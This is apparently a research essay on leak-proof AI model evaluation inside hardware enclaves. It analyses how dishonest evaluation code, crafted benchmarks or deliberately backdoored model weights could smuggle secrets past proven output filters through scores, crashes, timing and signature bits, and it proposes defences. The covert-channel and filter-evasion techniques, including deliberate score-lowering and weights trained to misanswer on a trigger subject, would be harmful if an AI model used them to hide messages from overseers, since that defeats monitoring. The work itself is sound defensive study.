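The programmer marks the secret data, and the hardware records the mark in one extra bit for every 64-bit word. The hardware copies the mark to the result of any calculation that uses the data. The programmer also lists the sequences of jumps and branches that are allowed to lead to an output, and stores a hash of each. While the enclave runs, the processor keeps a running hash of the branches it takes. When the program tries to write marked data outside the enclave, the processor compares this hash with the stored ones. If it finds no match, it writes zeros instead.

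Allaqband and colleagues tested KingsGuard with a program that monitors electrical transformers, where they had planted a bug that leaked unencrypted data. KingsGuard blocked the leak. Its additions increased the processor's logic by 10.8% and slowed programs by 5.69% on average.

The processor checks the program's path, not the content. If the dishonest marking function computes its 299 or 300 as `score := 299 + m17`, the program takes the same path in both cases, so the hash matches and the score is released.

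A hostile author may not need an approved path. The published summary of the marking rules covers arithmetic, loads and stores but has no rule for branches, so code that branches on m17 and then writes a constant 1 or 2 would apparently produce an unmarked value, which the processor lets out without checking the path. Allaqband and colleagues designed KingsGuard against outsiders who exploit bugs in honest code. It is a reasonable second defence if the filter or loader has an undiscovered bug, but it is weak protection against the evaluator. It also does not cover physical attacks or, unless the designer adds a separate defence, timing attacks.

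### What a proof costs in 2026

Until recently, the obvious objection to all this verification was the labour it required. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Even adding dynamic memory management to the finished Komodo took six person-months, including three person-weeks on the noninterference proofs.

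Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, have greatly weakened that objection. In October 2026 they announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total at 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

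The proofs cover 239 small test programs written for fuzzing, running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

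Even if Claude proved all of this for the 500-question filter, the result wouldn't limit what the filter discloses. A filter could copy m17 into all 500 marks and add them up while reading and writing only its own memory and exiting normally. Memory safety rules out accidents such as copying too many bytes, and it stops a malformed input from taking control of the filter. Limiting disclosure requires a theorem that compares two runs, as delimited release does. The proofs for RISC-V also don't carry over to the x86 code that Intel and AMD servers run, because a compiler produces different instructions for each.

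The new evidence still matters for the filter, which is tiny compared with most of those libraries. Comparing two runs of a few hundred instructions is a different kind of proof from verifying a file parser on every input, but it is probably much less work, so the effort required is no longer a good reason to leave the filter unproved.

### Checking the proof without trusting its author

Nobody needs to read 1.5 million lines of proof to check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof, even one written by an AI. The evaluator could therefore accept a proof written by the model owner's AI. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows that this works for very long proofs. Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days, and the company published them, so anyone with enough computing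 power can recheck them.

The older enclave proofs are less suitable for rivals. Moat, /CONFIDENTIAL, the Trusted Abstract Platform and Komodo all rely on Z3, a large program that searches for proofs. Both sides can rerun Z3, but a bug in it would mislead them both. Lean and similar systems instead produce a complete proof that a much smaller program can recheck, and each side can write or choose its own checker.

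The parties would then need to do four things:

1. Agree on the theorem, which should contain the exact bytes of the compiled filter.
2. Check the proof separately, each on its own computer with its own checker.
3. List every axiom that the proof uses, because a single false axiom can make anything provable.
4. Confirm that the bytes in the theorem are the ones in the enclave image they rebuilt, whose measurement the attestation reports.

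Without the last step, the proof could be about a different filter from the one running. The third step includes the formal model of the processor, which both sides have to accept.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A proof checker can't determine whether the theorem matches what the parties meant. For example, Parfait's 40-line specification contains a counter that makes the device use a new secret number for each signature. If an engineer left out the line that advances the counter, two signatures would share that number, and anyone who saw both could calculate the private key. Parfait could still prove that the circuit leaked nothing beyond its specification, because the specification itself would leak the key.

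A proof that the filter meets its specification could be correct without protecting the model owner. The specification might describe one record without limiting how many the enclave can release, or it might allow the release of a hash of the marks as well as their sum.

The parties can check a specification before they rely on it. Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved that every operation in their specification kept the monitor's records consistent, partly to gain confidence in the specification. For the filter, each party could write its own version and have an AI prove the two equivalent. If the versions disagreed about what happens at exactly 400 marks, the proof would fail. The step from a score to a record has only 501 possible inputs, so the parties can also run the compiled code on every one and compare the results with a table. They can't test all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations of marks,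 so that part still needs the proof.

### What the parties could prove now

The table estimates how far proofs could cover the 500-question test on an AMD or Intel server with a graphics processor (GPU).

| Layer | What the parties could prove now | What they would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the record from the score | Correct output for all 501 scores | The processor follows its manual |
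| Adding up the marks | The record depends on the marks only through their sum | The formal model of the instructions is right |
| Encryption and hashing in the loader | Correct code, by reusing verified libraries | The mathematics behind the encryption is sound |
| Evaluation code on the main processor | No access to the filter's memory and no other exit, if every check succeeds | The score is honest |
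| Security module in the virtual machine | Correct behaviour and information flow, as for VeriSMo | AMD's firmware works as modelled |
| Linux kernel and GPU driver | Properties of selected parts | The rest neither leaks secrets nor alters the filter |
| GPU firmware and circuits | Nothing, from any of the proofs described here | Everything |
| Main processor's firmware and circuits | Properties of models | The product matches the model, and nobody tampers with it |

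The work in the first two rows is realistic within weeks, given a specification that both sides accept. The most worrying of the remaining assumptions are those about the kernel and the GPU driver. The driver normally runs with the kernel's privileges, which let it read and change the memory of every ordinary program in the virtual machine, including the filter. It also handles the weights, questions and answers going to and from the GPU.

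Moving the filter to its own enclave, or to the protected level that VeriSMo uses, would stop a faulty driver from altering it. The driver could still send secrets out without passing them through the filter, because the kernel controls the network connection. MICA's policies could cut that connection, but they would need an exception for the GPU, because on current servers the driver usually passes encrypted data to the GPU through memory that the host can read. Security would then still depend on the driver encrypting that data.

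## Can a permitted field carry a hidden message past a correct filter?

Even if every layer under the filter works as intended and the parties have proved the filter correct, it can't determine whether a score of 237 is a true count or an entry in a code book that the evaluation code's author shares with the recipient.

Sceptics use an argument decades older than enclaves to conclude that no filter can stop a programmer from sending a hidden message through a field that the parties want to read.

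### From computer bills to missile silos

Lampson described the confinement problem in terms of a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. It can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. The customer can use wrong results as evidence to demand compensation, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

The customer can't block every output, since the program's owner needs a copy of the bill. A dishonest program could encode part of the data in the amount billed. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut the hidden message to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

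Gustavus Simmons, of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, met the same problem in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could hide extra information, at first only a couple of bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos.

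Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a code in which every approved message has two encrypted forms. Both decrypt to the same text, but the sender uses one form for 0 and the other for 1. The Americans could therefore have decrypted every message before passing it on, found exactly the text they expected, and still missed the hidden bit. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the US National Security Agency thought such a leak would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the system's cost, not the leak, ended the plan. It also reports that a reader suspected Simmons had misremembered which missile was involved.

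Because the work was classified, Simmons published the problem in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the puzzle a ruse to get academics interested. They also describe a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Rewording removes the sender's choice of words but keeps the meaning, much as a canonical encoding does for a record. This doesn't work for a score, because changing the number changes the score.

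### How much one release can carry

The parties run the test because they don't know the score, so the filter has to accept every score that an honest test might produce. A dishonest program can pick any of those scores and still pass the filter. If the filter accepts N different records, the program's choice among them can carry up to log2(N) bits.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that no program can exceed this limit, whatever the secret is. A program reaches the limit when the secret fully determines the output and every output is equally likely.

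| What the record contains | Possible records | Most that one release can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A pass flag alone | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 500 | 501 | 9.0 bits |
| Ten category scores from 0 to 50 | 51¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 56.7 bits |

Ten category scores are a natural request, but together they could encode any 12-letter word. The single score has too few possible values to cover even the 676 two-letter combinations.

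The filter could lower the limit by rejecting implausible scores. If public tests suggested a score in the 200s, a filter that accepted only 200 to 299 would allow 6.6 bits. It would also suppress a genuine score of 430, and finding surprises like that is one of the main reasons to run a test.

### Why statistics may not expose the message

Thijsman and colleagues suggested statistical tests as one kind of output filter. An auditor might use such tests to look for odd patterns in a program's results that could reveal dishonesty, but a theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, limits what the tests can achieve.

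In their model, a warden can study as many honest messages as it likes. It then receives messages that are either all honest or all carrying hidden text, and must decide which. They prove that a sender and recipient who share a secret key can hide text so well that no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing. The proof, like ordinary encryption, relies on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires honest messages to be unpredictable enough that none has a probability of one half or more.

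The sender must be able to produce fresh honest messages on demand. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer may not be able to do this, but inference code can run the model again. If the model picks its words partly at random, it might score 231 on one run and 240 on the next, so the score could be unpredictable enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem does not apply if the agreed model and questions can produce only one score, because the honest output is then completely predictable. The parties would therefore gain more by removing the randomness than by searching for suspicious scores.

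### What nine bits can reveal

Nine bits per run are far too few to steal a model. A model with four billion 16-bit weights contains 64 billion bits, so copying it through the score would take about seven billion runs.

Eight bits are enough to answer questions the code's author chose beforehand. A model owner could write inference code that checks whether the benchmark mentions a particular pathogen. That fact might be more useful to a rival state than the rest of the benchmark, because it shows what the evaluator's experts are worried about. Evaluation code could answer eight yes-or-no questions about the model in one record, or give the number of the only question the model refused.

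The inference code has less control over the score than the evaluation code, because it supplies answers but doesn't mark them. It can deliberately lose marks, though it can't be sure of gaining any. If the owner expects a score of about 300, the code can clearly signal "yes" by losing 100 marks. In a test of skill, this would make the model look less capable, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the owner may want a low score anyway.

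An honest record often reveals much less than the limit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a guess at a random 64-bit password. Its yes-or-no answer could carry one bit but leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. A pass flag for a model that everyone is 99% sure will pass reveals only 0.08 bits on average. A dishonest author can leak the full bit by using the flag to answer a different question whose two answers are equally likely.

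Averages can also hide a serious risk, as Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows with two programs. Applied to a random 16-bit secret, they give these results:

| Program | Average leak | Chance of guessing the whole secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1 | 2.2 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Prints the last three bits of the secret | 3 bits | 1 in 8,192 |

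The first program leaks less on average than the second but is far more dangerous. The number of possible outputs is a better indicator of the danger, since the first program has 8,193 and the second has eight.

The same count limits the risk in the 500-question test. For each of the 501 possible records, a recipient has one best guess at the secret. If no guess had more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right beforehand, the recipient's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the record is at most 501 in a million, or about 1 in 2,000. A 128-bit encryption key therefore stays safe after one release, but the score could exactly identify a secret with only a few hundred possible values.

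### Models that hid their training data

A permitted field can be much larger than a score. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied a case where the field was an entire trained model. A data owner trains the model with code from an outside supplier. The code can't contact the supplier while it runs, and everything except the model is erased afterwards. The data owner releases the model if its accuracy on new data looks normal.

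Other researchers had already proposed a cloud service along these lines, to assure data owners that a secret training algorithm couldn't leak their data. Song and colleagues showed that isolation wasn't enough, because the supplier's code could, with fairly small changes to ordinary training, produce models that also stored part of the training data. Across five standard collections of images and text, these models were nearly as accurate as normally trained ones. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents.

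In a harder version of the attack, the supplier could only send the model inputs and read the labels it returned. One model labelled faces as male or female, so each reply contained a single bit. The researchers still reconstructed 17 complete faces from its training data.

The accuracy check failed because, as the sceptics say, it had to accept any good model, and these were good models. The face experiment also shows that a one-bit field offers little protection if a recipient can use it without limit, so the parties to an evaluation have to agree on the number of runs as well as the size of the record.

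The models in the experiment had at most 2.6 million parameters, so a modern language model has far more room for hidden data. Two later papers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), address how to detect theft in the other direction, where someone hides a model's weights in the text it sends to users.

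### Leaving the program no choice

The sceptics assume that the filter can't tell which score is the right one. The parties can remove that assumption by agreeing on exactly how to calculate it:

`score = F(model, benchmark, seed)`

F is a public function, and the seed is a number that determines every random choice during the run. The parties fix the model and benchmark in advance by their hashes. If a proof shows that the program always outputs F of those inputs, only one record is acceptable for any particular run, so N is 1 and log2(N) is 0. The recipients still learn the score, which depends on both parties' secrets, but the program can't vary the record to send them a hidden message.

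Lampson proposed the same solution for bills and called it masking. The customer determines the bill instead of the program. He admitted that this sounds absurd, but the program can reject the job, as a supplier can reject a purchase order. The supplier could publish its pricing rules, and a trusted intermediary could calculate the bill from them. The enclave that Trask and colleagues describe for the Millionaires' Problem also works this way, because the millionaires supply only their bank balances.

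For the 500-question test, the proof would have to cover the whole path from the files to the record:

1. loading the model and benchmark that match the agreed hashes
2. turning each question into input for the model
3. running the model and choosing its answer
4. marking the answer
5. adding up the marks and writing the record

A proof of delimited release that starts with the 500 marks covers only the last step, so the program keeps all nine bits.

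No existing proof covers the third step for a large model, because none extends to the circuits of a graphics processor. A proof is more realistic for a small model on an ordinary processor. For anything larger, the parties would have to compare results from separate runs, which works only if the calculation gives the same result each time it is run honestly.

### Secret code, random sampling and rounding

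The parties can't agree on F if one of them isn't allowed to read it. They could define F as "whatever the program with this hash computes", but then F would include any message the author had written into the program.

Imamura's auditing enclave could confirm that secret evaluation code follows a marking rule if the evaluator publishes the rule. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, where the rule only compares two letters. It is harder for inference code, because a full description of what the code computes would reveal the model's design. In the Gemini pilot, where some of Google's code went unchecked, the parties had no complete F to prove anything about.

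Random sampling can let a hidden message through even when all the code is public. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random. Different picks can lead to different answers and scores, all of them genuine outputs of the public code. Whoever chooses the seed, the number that determines these picks, could try thousands of seeds and keep one whose score carries the message.

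The parties can prevent this by choosing the seed together. After fixing the model and benchmark, each sends the enclave a secret random number, and the loader combines the two. As long as one party chose its number at random and kept it secret, the other can't steer the result. But the parties need to read the code that uses the seed, because secret code could ignore it. They could instead have the software always pick the most probable token, which needs no seed, but the test would then measure the model under different conditions from normal use.

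Rounding can change the score even with a fixed seed. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may change the order of additions between runs. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, which may then change the rest of the answer.

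A dishonest program can hide some data in this variation. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that fixed-seed checks slow the theft of weights through a model's text about 200-fold, but that such near-ties keep the checks from stopping it.

Engineers can fix the order of every calculation, but this slows the program, as the handwriting test by Thijsman and colleagues showed. With only five hundred questions, two rivals could probably accept a slower run.

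### Running the test again

Lampson's point about evidence helps the defenders because a program that hides a message in the score normally has to report a wrong score, which a second calculation can expose.

The second calculation needs different code, because the evaluator's program will produce the same false score on another machine. Someone else has to write this code from the agreed description of F, and the enclave can then run both programs and compare the results. This takes twice as much computing, and the second programmer has to know the design of the model.

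Checking only a sample of answers takes less work than checking them all, but is less likely to catch cheating. If a dishonest program changes ten marks, rechecking 50 random questions out of 500 catches it about 65% of the time. If it changes only one mark, which is enough to turn a 299 into a 300, the chance is 10%.

The enclave also has to allow for legitimate differences between the two runs. If it accepts any score within two marks of the recalculated one, five scores are acceptable instead of 501, and the program can still hide 2.3 bits in its choice of score.

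### Coarser scores and added noise

The parties can reduce the limit further by releasing less detail. The table compares four ways to release the score, which is rounded down in the second and third rows. The last column gives the share of scores for which an honest difference of up to two marks could change the released value.

| What the filter releases | Possible values | Limit without a second run | Scores affected by a two-mark difference |
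|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 501 | 9.0 bits | 100% |
| A multiple of 10 | 51 | 5.7 bits | 40% |
| A multiple of 50 | 11 | 3.5 bits | 8% |
| Only whether the score is at least 400 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.8% |

Coarser scores work best when combined with a second run. If the recalculated score is 237, all five acceptable scores from 235 to 239 round down to 200, so the program can't affect which score is released. It can do so only if the recalculated score is close to a rounding boundary, as 249 is. However, recipients can't distinguish a model that scores 201 from one that scores 249.

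Adding noise is less effective against a hidden message. Suppose the filter adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the score. A recipient could then tell 299 from 300 in only about one run in 21. But dishonest code could report 100 or 400, which the recipient would never confuse. If the code spaced its scores 21 marks apart, it could send any of 24 messages without error, or about 4.6 bits.

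Rounding to the nearest multiple of 21 gives almost the same limit with the same maximum error of ten marks, and it doesn't need a source of randomness. Noise is still useful for hiding how much any one question contributed to an honest score. If the parties use noise, the filter has to generate it, because untrusted code could choose a "random" number that carries a message.

### Honest code with a crafted input

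Even if the parties overcome all these difficulties and every program computes F exactly, one party can still choose its input so that a correctly computed score reveals something specific.

In the Millionaires' Problem, a millionaire who wants to know whether the other has more than £5 million can enter £5 million instead of their real balance. The program compares the two numbers correctly and gives the answer, so no proof about the code would prevent this.

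An evaluator could submit 500 rewordings of one question. The score would be close to 500 if the model could answer the question and close to 0 if it couldn't. This has the same effect as code that copies one mark over all the others, but it requires no malicious code.

A more careful evaluator could learn eight facts at once. The benchmark would contain one question about the first fact, two about the second, four about the third, and so on up to 128 about the eighth. The remaining 245 questions would be ones that any model gets right. Subtracting 245 from the score and writing the result in binary would give the eight answers, if the model answered each group consistently.

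A model owner can craft the weights in a similar way. It could train the model to answer wrongly whenever a question mentions a certain subject. A score well below what the owner expected would then show that the benchmark covers that subject. Publishing the inference code wouldn't expose the trick, because the rule is in the weights. The experiment by Song and colleagues makes this plausible, since their models learned a hidden second task without getting noticeably worse at the first. The hash in the record discourages the trick if customers check that they are getting the tested model, because the owner would have to sell them the sabotaged one.

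Robust declassification flags the evaluator's influence over what comes out, but the parties have to endorse the benchmark if they want a test at all. They can make crafting harder by restricting the inputs:

- **Rules on content.** A program in the enclave could reject near-duplicate questions and limit the number on each topic. It would need a reliable way to recognise a rewording.
- **An outside author.** In the Gemini pilot, data providers wrote the prompts under strict confidentiality and rules about their origin, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even within its own working groups. An evaluator who uses such a benchmark has less opportunity to build in a question about one particular model.
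- **A random draw.** The evaluator could submit 5,000 questions, from which the enclave picks 500 using the joint seed. A question that appears only once would have a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the evaluator couldn't count on it. The draw wouldn't help if all 5,000 were about the same fact.

None of these measures completely excludes crafted inputs, but the size of the record limits how much they can leak. One score can reveal at most nine bits, however a party crafts its input.

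### No guarantee, a limit or exclusion

What a filter can guarantee about hidden messages depends on how many records it would accept for the inputs the parties supplied.

| What the filter or enclave checks | Guarantee | Hidden message in one release |
|---|---|---|
| That text or a model looks normal | None of practical use | Potentially thousands of bits or more |
| That the record contains a score from 0 to 500 | A limit | Up to 9.0 bits |
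| The same, with a proof that the filter only adds up the marks | The same limit | Up to 9.0 bits |
| That independently written code gives a score within two marks | A lower limit on the program's choice | Up to 2.3 bits from the program, and up to 9.0 through a crafted input |
| That the score is exactly F of the agreed inputs | Exclusion of messages chosen by the program | None from the program, and up to 9.0 bits through a crafted input |

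A filter that checks only the format can limit a hidden message but can't exclude it, even if the filter is proved correct, so the sceptics are right about the first three rows. Their argument fails in the last row because the filter no longer has to accept every plausible score.

Two companies testing a commercial model can probably accept nine bits if they also limit the number of runs. If a state's secret is a single yes or no, a pass flag is enough to reveal it, so unread code shouldn't set that flag. The state should insist on public code, an exactly repeatable calculation, and a benchmark that the other side didn't write alone.

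## Can secrets leave by timing, failures or signatures?

A program that must report exactly 237 can still vary when it reports it, or crash instead. If it controls the signature on the record, it can also use any of many valid signatures. The filter checks only the record's 68 bytes, which are the same whatever the timing or signature and never appear if the program crashes first.

The table shows how much information each choice could carry in the 500-question test if the choice were unrestricted and an outside accomplice could observe it perfectly.

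| What an outsider sees | Example | Most it can carry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of release | Any second within an hour | 11.8 bits | Release at an agreed time |
| Packet sizes | The 68 bytes, split anywhere | 67 bits | One message of fixed size |
| Number of messages | Up to 500 progress reports | 9.0 bits | No progress reports |
| Crash or refusal | A record or nothing | 1 bit | A limit on attempts |
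| Error code | One of 20 codes | 4.3 bits | A single failure code |
| Error text | One line of 80 characters | About 526 bits | A single failure code |

The figure for packet sizes comes from the 67 gaps between the 68 bytes, because code that controls the connection could start a new packet at any gap. Leaks through crashes are the only ones without a complete remedy, because nobody can guarantee that a run will succeed.

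### How a crash can reveal more than one bit

Delimited release compares only runs that finish. Researchers often justified this kind of definition by saying that a program which either finishes or hangs reveals at most one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this fails once a program produces output along the way. Their example counts upwards:

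```
for i = 0 to maximum
    output i
    if i = secret then loop forever
```

A program can leak a secret number by outputting numbers in order and hanging when it reaches the secret, so that the last number to appear is the secret. Three tools for checking information flow, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept programs like this because the output line doesn't depend on the secret, and the line that tests the secret neither outputs nor assigns anything.

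To measure the leak, Askarov and colleagues had the program save each number in shared memory, where a second process watched for the count to stop. A 32-bit secret leaked in under six seconds. They estimated that a credit card number would take about 18½ days and a 128-bit key far too long to be practical. A crash leaks the secret as well as an endless loop does, so a time limit on the program doesn't remove the problem.

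They also proved that no program accepted by such tools can do much better than counting. For any given public input, the tools allow only one sequence of outputs, and the secret can affect only where it stops. Someone who watches up to t outputs can therefore see at most t + 1 outcomes, which carry at most log2(t + 1) bits. Learning an N-bit secret with certainty takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs.

If the enclave reported "question finished" after each of the 500 questions, evaluation code could send 9.0 bits by crashing at a chosen question, even though the message never varies. With no progress reports and a single acceptable record, the code can only produce that record or fail, which sends one bit.

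### One message at an agreed time

An enclave can't simply hold the record until six o'clock, because the machine's owner may control its clock. Cheu and colleagues found a trusted source of time difficult to obtain even for Google's key service. The parties can supply the time themselves:

1. At 18:00, each party sends the enclave a signed request for the result.
2. When both requests have arrived, the filter stops all the other programs, so they can't delay its reply by keeping the processor busy.
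3. The filter sends one message of fixed size, containing either the record or the failure code.

The failure code can use the same 68 bytes, with `FF FF` in place of the score. It covers every kind of failure, including a crash, a score of 60,000 and a run that is still going at 18:00. Sending the chip's attestation report with the record adds 1,184 bytes, according to the field sizes in Debian's *abi.go*, a file from a program that reads these reports. The total of 1,252 bytes fits in one ordinary network packet.

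This approach wastes machine time and hides the causes of failures. If the run normally takes five hours and the parties allow eight, an expensive machine sits idle for three. If the graphics processor runs out of memory at question 431, both parties receive `FF FF`, and neither can read the log to find out why or tell whether the failure was a deliberate signal. The Two-Way Confidential VM has a similar rule. Thijsman and colleagues say that a run that fails partway produces no output, and that the provider should then destroy the virtual machine and the participants should start again.

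Allowing restarts lets dishonest code leak more, because it can choose which attempt succeeds. If the parties allow three attempts, the code can succeed on any of them with any of 501 scores, or fail every time. That makes 1,504 outcomes and raises the limit from 9.0 bits to 10.6. Where only one score is acceptable, there are four outcomes, or two bits. The parties should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and find ordinary bugs in a rehearsal with a fake model and a fake benchmark, where full error messages can't reveal secrets. A rehearsal won't catch every bug, because a real question might, for example, be longer than any of the fake ones.

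### What the machine's owner still sees

Releasing the record at 18:00 hides the finishing time from a remote recipient, but the machine's owner can see when the processors go idle, so evaluation code could still signal to the owner by varying when it finishes. Keeping the processors busy until the release would hide this only if the extra work looked the same as the real work from outside. Having a neutral party host the machine is more dependable. Parfait's proof, which covers timing down to the clock cycle, could protect a filter on its own small chip, but not the server that runs the model.

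Most enclave systems leave timing to somebody else:

| System | What it restricts | What it excludes or hasn't solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | Output length and calls to the operating system | Execution time |
| Two-Way Confidential VM | Undeclared outputs | Timing, other side channels and denial of service |
| MICA | Shared memory and events that hand control to the host | Timing, leaks through shared processor parts such as caches, and denial of service |
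| Google's private analytics | What the results reveal about each upload | Lengths of encrypted data, timing and patterns of memory access |

Thijsman and colleagues warn that untrusted code could use delays to send data out, and that defence becomes very difficult when several parties supply such code, but they leave the analysis to future work. Al Sadi and colleagues go a little further with MICA, whose firmware could add noise to the rate of events that reach the host, but describe this as a best-effort measure. These gaps are reasonable when the aim is to protect honest code from a curious host, but harder to accept when a rival wrote the code and may also be able to time the machine from close by.

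### Free space in the attestation report

An attestation report also leaves the enclave, and on AMD's SEV-SNP it includes a 64-byte field that the enclave fills itself. That field can carry 512 bits, compared with nine for the score. Even if a design used half the field for a hash and left the rest free, the remaining 32 bytes could hold a 256-bit encryption key.

The final report in the 500-question test has no spare space for a secret, because its 64 bytes hold hashes of the record and the enclave's public key, which both parties can recompute. But if unread evaluation code could request a report and send it out, an accomplice would have the secret before anyone noticed a wrong hash. Only the filter should therefore be able to request reports once the secrets are inside. The 32-byte launch field is safer because the hypervisor fills it before the enclave receives any secrets.

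Secrets could also leak through the attestation report's 512-byte signature field. The signature is two 72-byte numbers, which leaves 368 bytes unused. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the signature covers only the 672 bytes before the field, so changing the unused bytes doesn't invalidate it. A program that forwards the report could hide 2,944 bits there if the recipients' software ignored those bytes. The filter should set them to zero, and recipients should reject any report in which they aren't zero.

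### Hidden messages in a valid signature

AMD's chips sign reports with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme that needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. If h is the hash of the message, d the private key, and G and n public constants, the signature is the pair (r, s):

```
r = x-coordinate of k·G, mod n
s = (h + r·d) / k, mod n
```

Almost any k below n gives a valid signature, so whoever picks k can hide a message in it. The signer could try different values of k until the last eight bits of r match an eight-bit secret, which takes 256 attempts on average. An accomplice who knows the private key can read much more, because rearranging the second line to k = (h + r·d) / s recovers k itself, which has up to 384 bits in AMD's version. Simmons's treaty sensors had the same kind of weakness. *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl, Annessi and Zseby, 2018) describes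 such channels in newer signature schemes and points out that neither network operators nor legitimate recipients notice anything suspicious.

In the 500-question test, the chip picks k, so the evaluation code can't set it directly. But if the chip uses a new k each time, code with access to the reporting function could keep requesting reports and release only one whose signature happened to match its hidden message. At the 4.4 milliseconds per report that Thijsman and colleagues measured, matching 16 chosen bits would take about five minutes on average, and each further bit would double the time. A filter that requests one report and sends it regardless of its signature prevents this.

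The parties might instead have the enclave sign the record, using a version of ECDSA that calculates k from the private key and the message. An honest signer then always produces the same signature for the same record. But recipients can't check that the signer followed this rule, because recalculating k requires the private key. Their software tests only whether r and s are valid for the record and the public key, and a signature made with any k passes that test. Recipients therefore have to rely on the attestation and on their review of the signing code.

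*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) shows that an attacker who replaces a signing program with an altered one can leak the signing key over many signatures. For a broad class of schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough. Even a user who knows the key can't detect the change from the signatures. The attack also works on some deterministic schemes made by removing the randomness from a randomized one. Such a slow leak is no great danger to an enclave that signs one record and shuts down, but it would be a great danger to a service that signs thousands.

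Removing randomness from signing can also help a rival that owns and houses the machine, since it is well placed to observe the computation or cause errors in it. *Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures with Additional Randomness* (Preuß Mattsson, 2022) recommends adding some randomness back, because researchers found that deterministic signing can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

### Signatures with only one valid form

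A unique signature scheme has exactly one valid signature for each message, so the signer has nothing to choose. RSA signatures can work this way if the scheme hashes the record without adding random data. Recipients check that

`signatureᵉ mod N = hash of the record`

where N and e make up the public key. With an honestly made key, only one number below N passes. If the signature is valid, it can't contain a hidden message, whatever code produced it.

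Ateniese and colleagues proved that unique signatures stay unforgeable against altered signing programs, provided that the programs almost always produce valid signatures for every message. They note that such schemes are among the fastest and most established available. Their proof has two limits that matter here:

- **Honest keys.** The definition assumes that somebody made the key honestly. An RSA key with e = 3 and badly chosen primes can allow nine valid signatures for some records, which could hide 3.2 bits. Reviewed code should therefore generate the key before any secrets arrive.
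- **Secret triggers.** An altered program could sign normally until it receives one particular message, then output the private key instead of a signature. Testing is very unlikely to find the trigger.

A separate program deals with the trigger by checking every signature before release. Ateniese and colleagues call this program a reverse firewall. It uses only public information, and if a signature is invalid, it blocks the output and stops permanently. They proved that it has to stop, because otherwise the signing program could send a bit with each signature by choosing whether to make it valid, much like the program that crashes at a chosen question.

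The parties can't change the signature scheme that AMD's chips use, but they can have the chip sign before anyone uploads a secret. The enclave first generates an RSA key, and the chip signs a report that contains the key's hash. After the run, the filter releases only the record and its RSA signature. The chip's signature can't reveal the weights or the questions, because the chip made it before they arrived. This relies on the RSA key staying secret during the run.

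Recipients should check the result with software they built themselves. *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) extends the study of altered programs to those that contain no secret key, such as hash functions and signature checkers.

Encrypting the record can bring the problem back, since most encryption also uses random numbers. The parties could leave the record unencrypted if they don't mind the machine's owner seeing the score. Otherwise, they can agree on a key and a counter value in advance, so that each record has only one encrypted form.

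### A gateway around the machine

The filter writes the record but not the network packet that carries it. For each new connection, the enclave's kernel normally chooses a port number and a starting sequence number, which can carry about 15 and 32 bits respectively. Code that controlled the kernel could hide five times as much data in these two fields as in the score.

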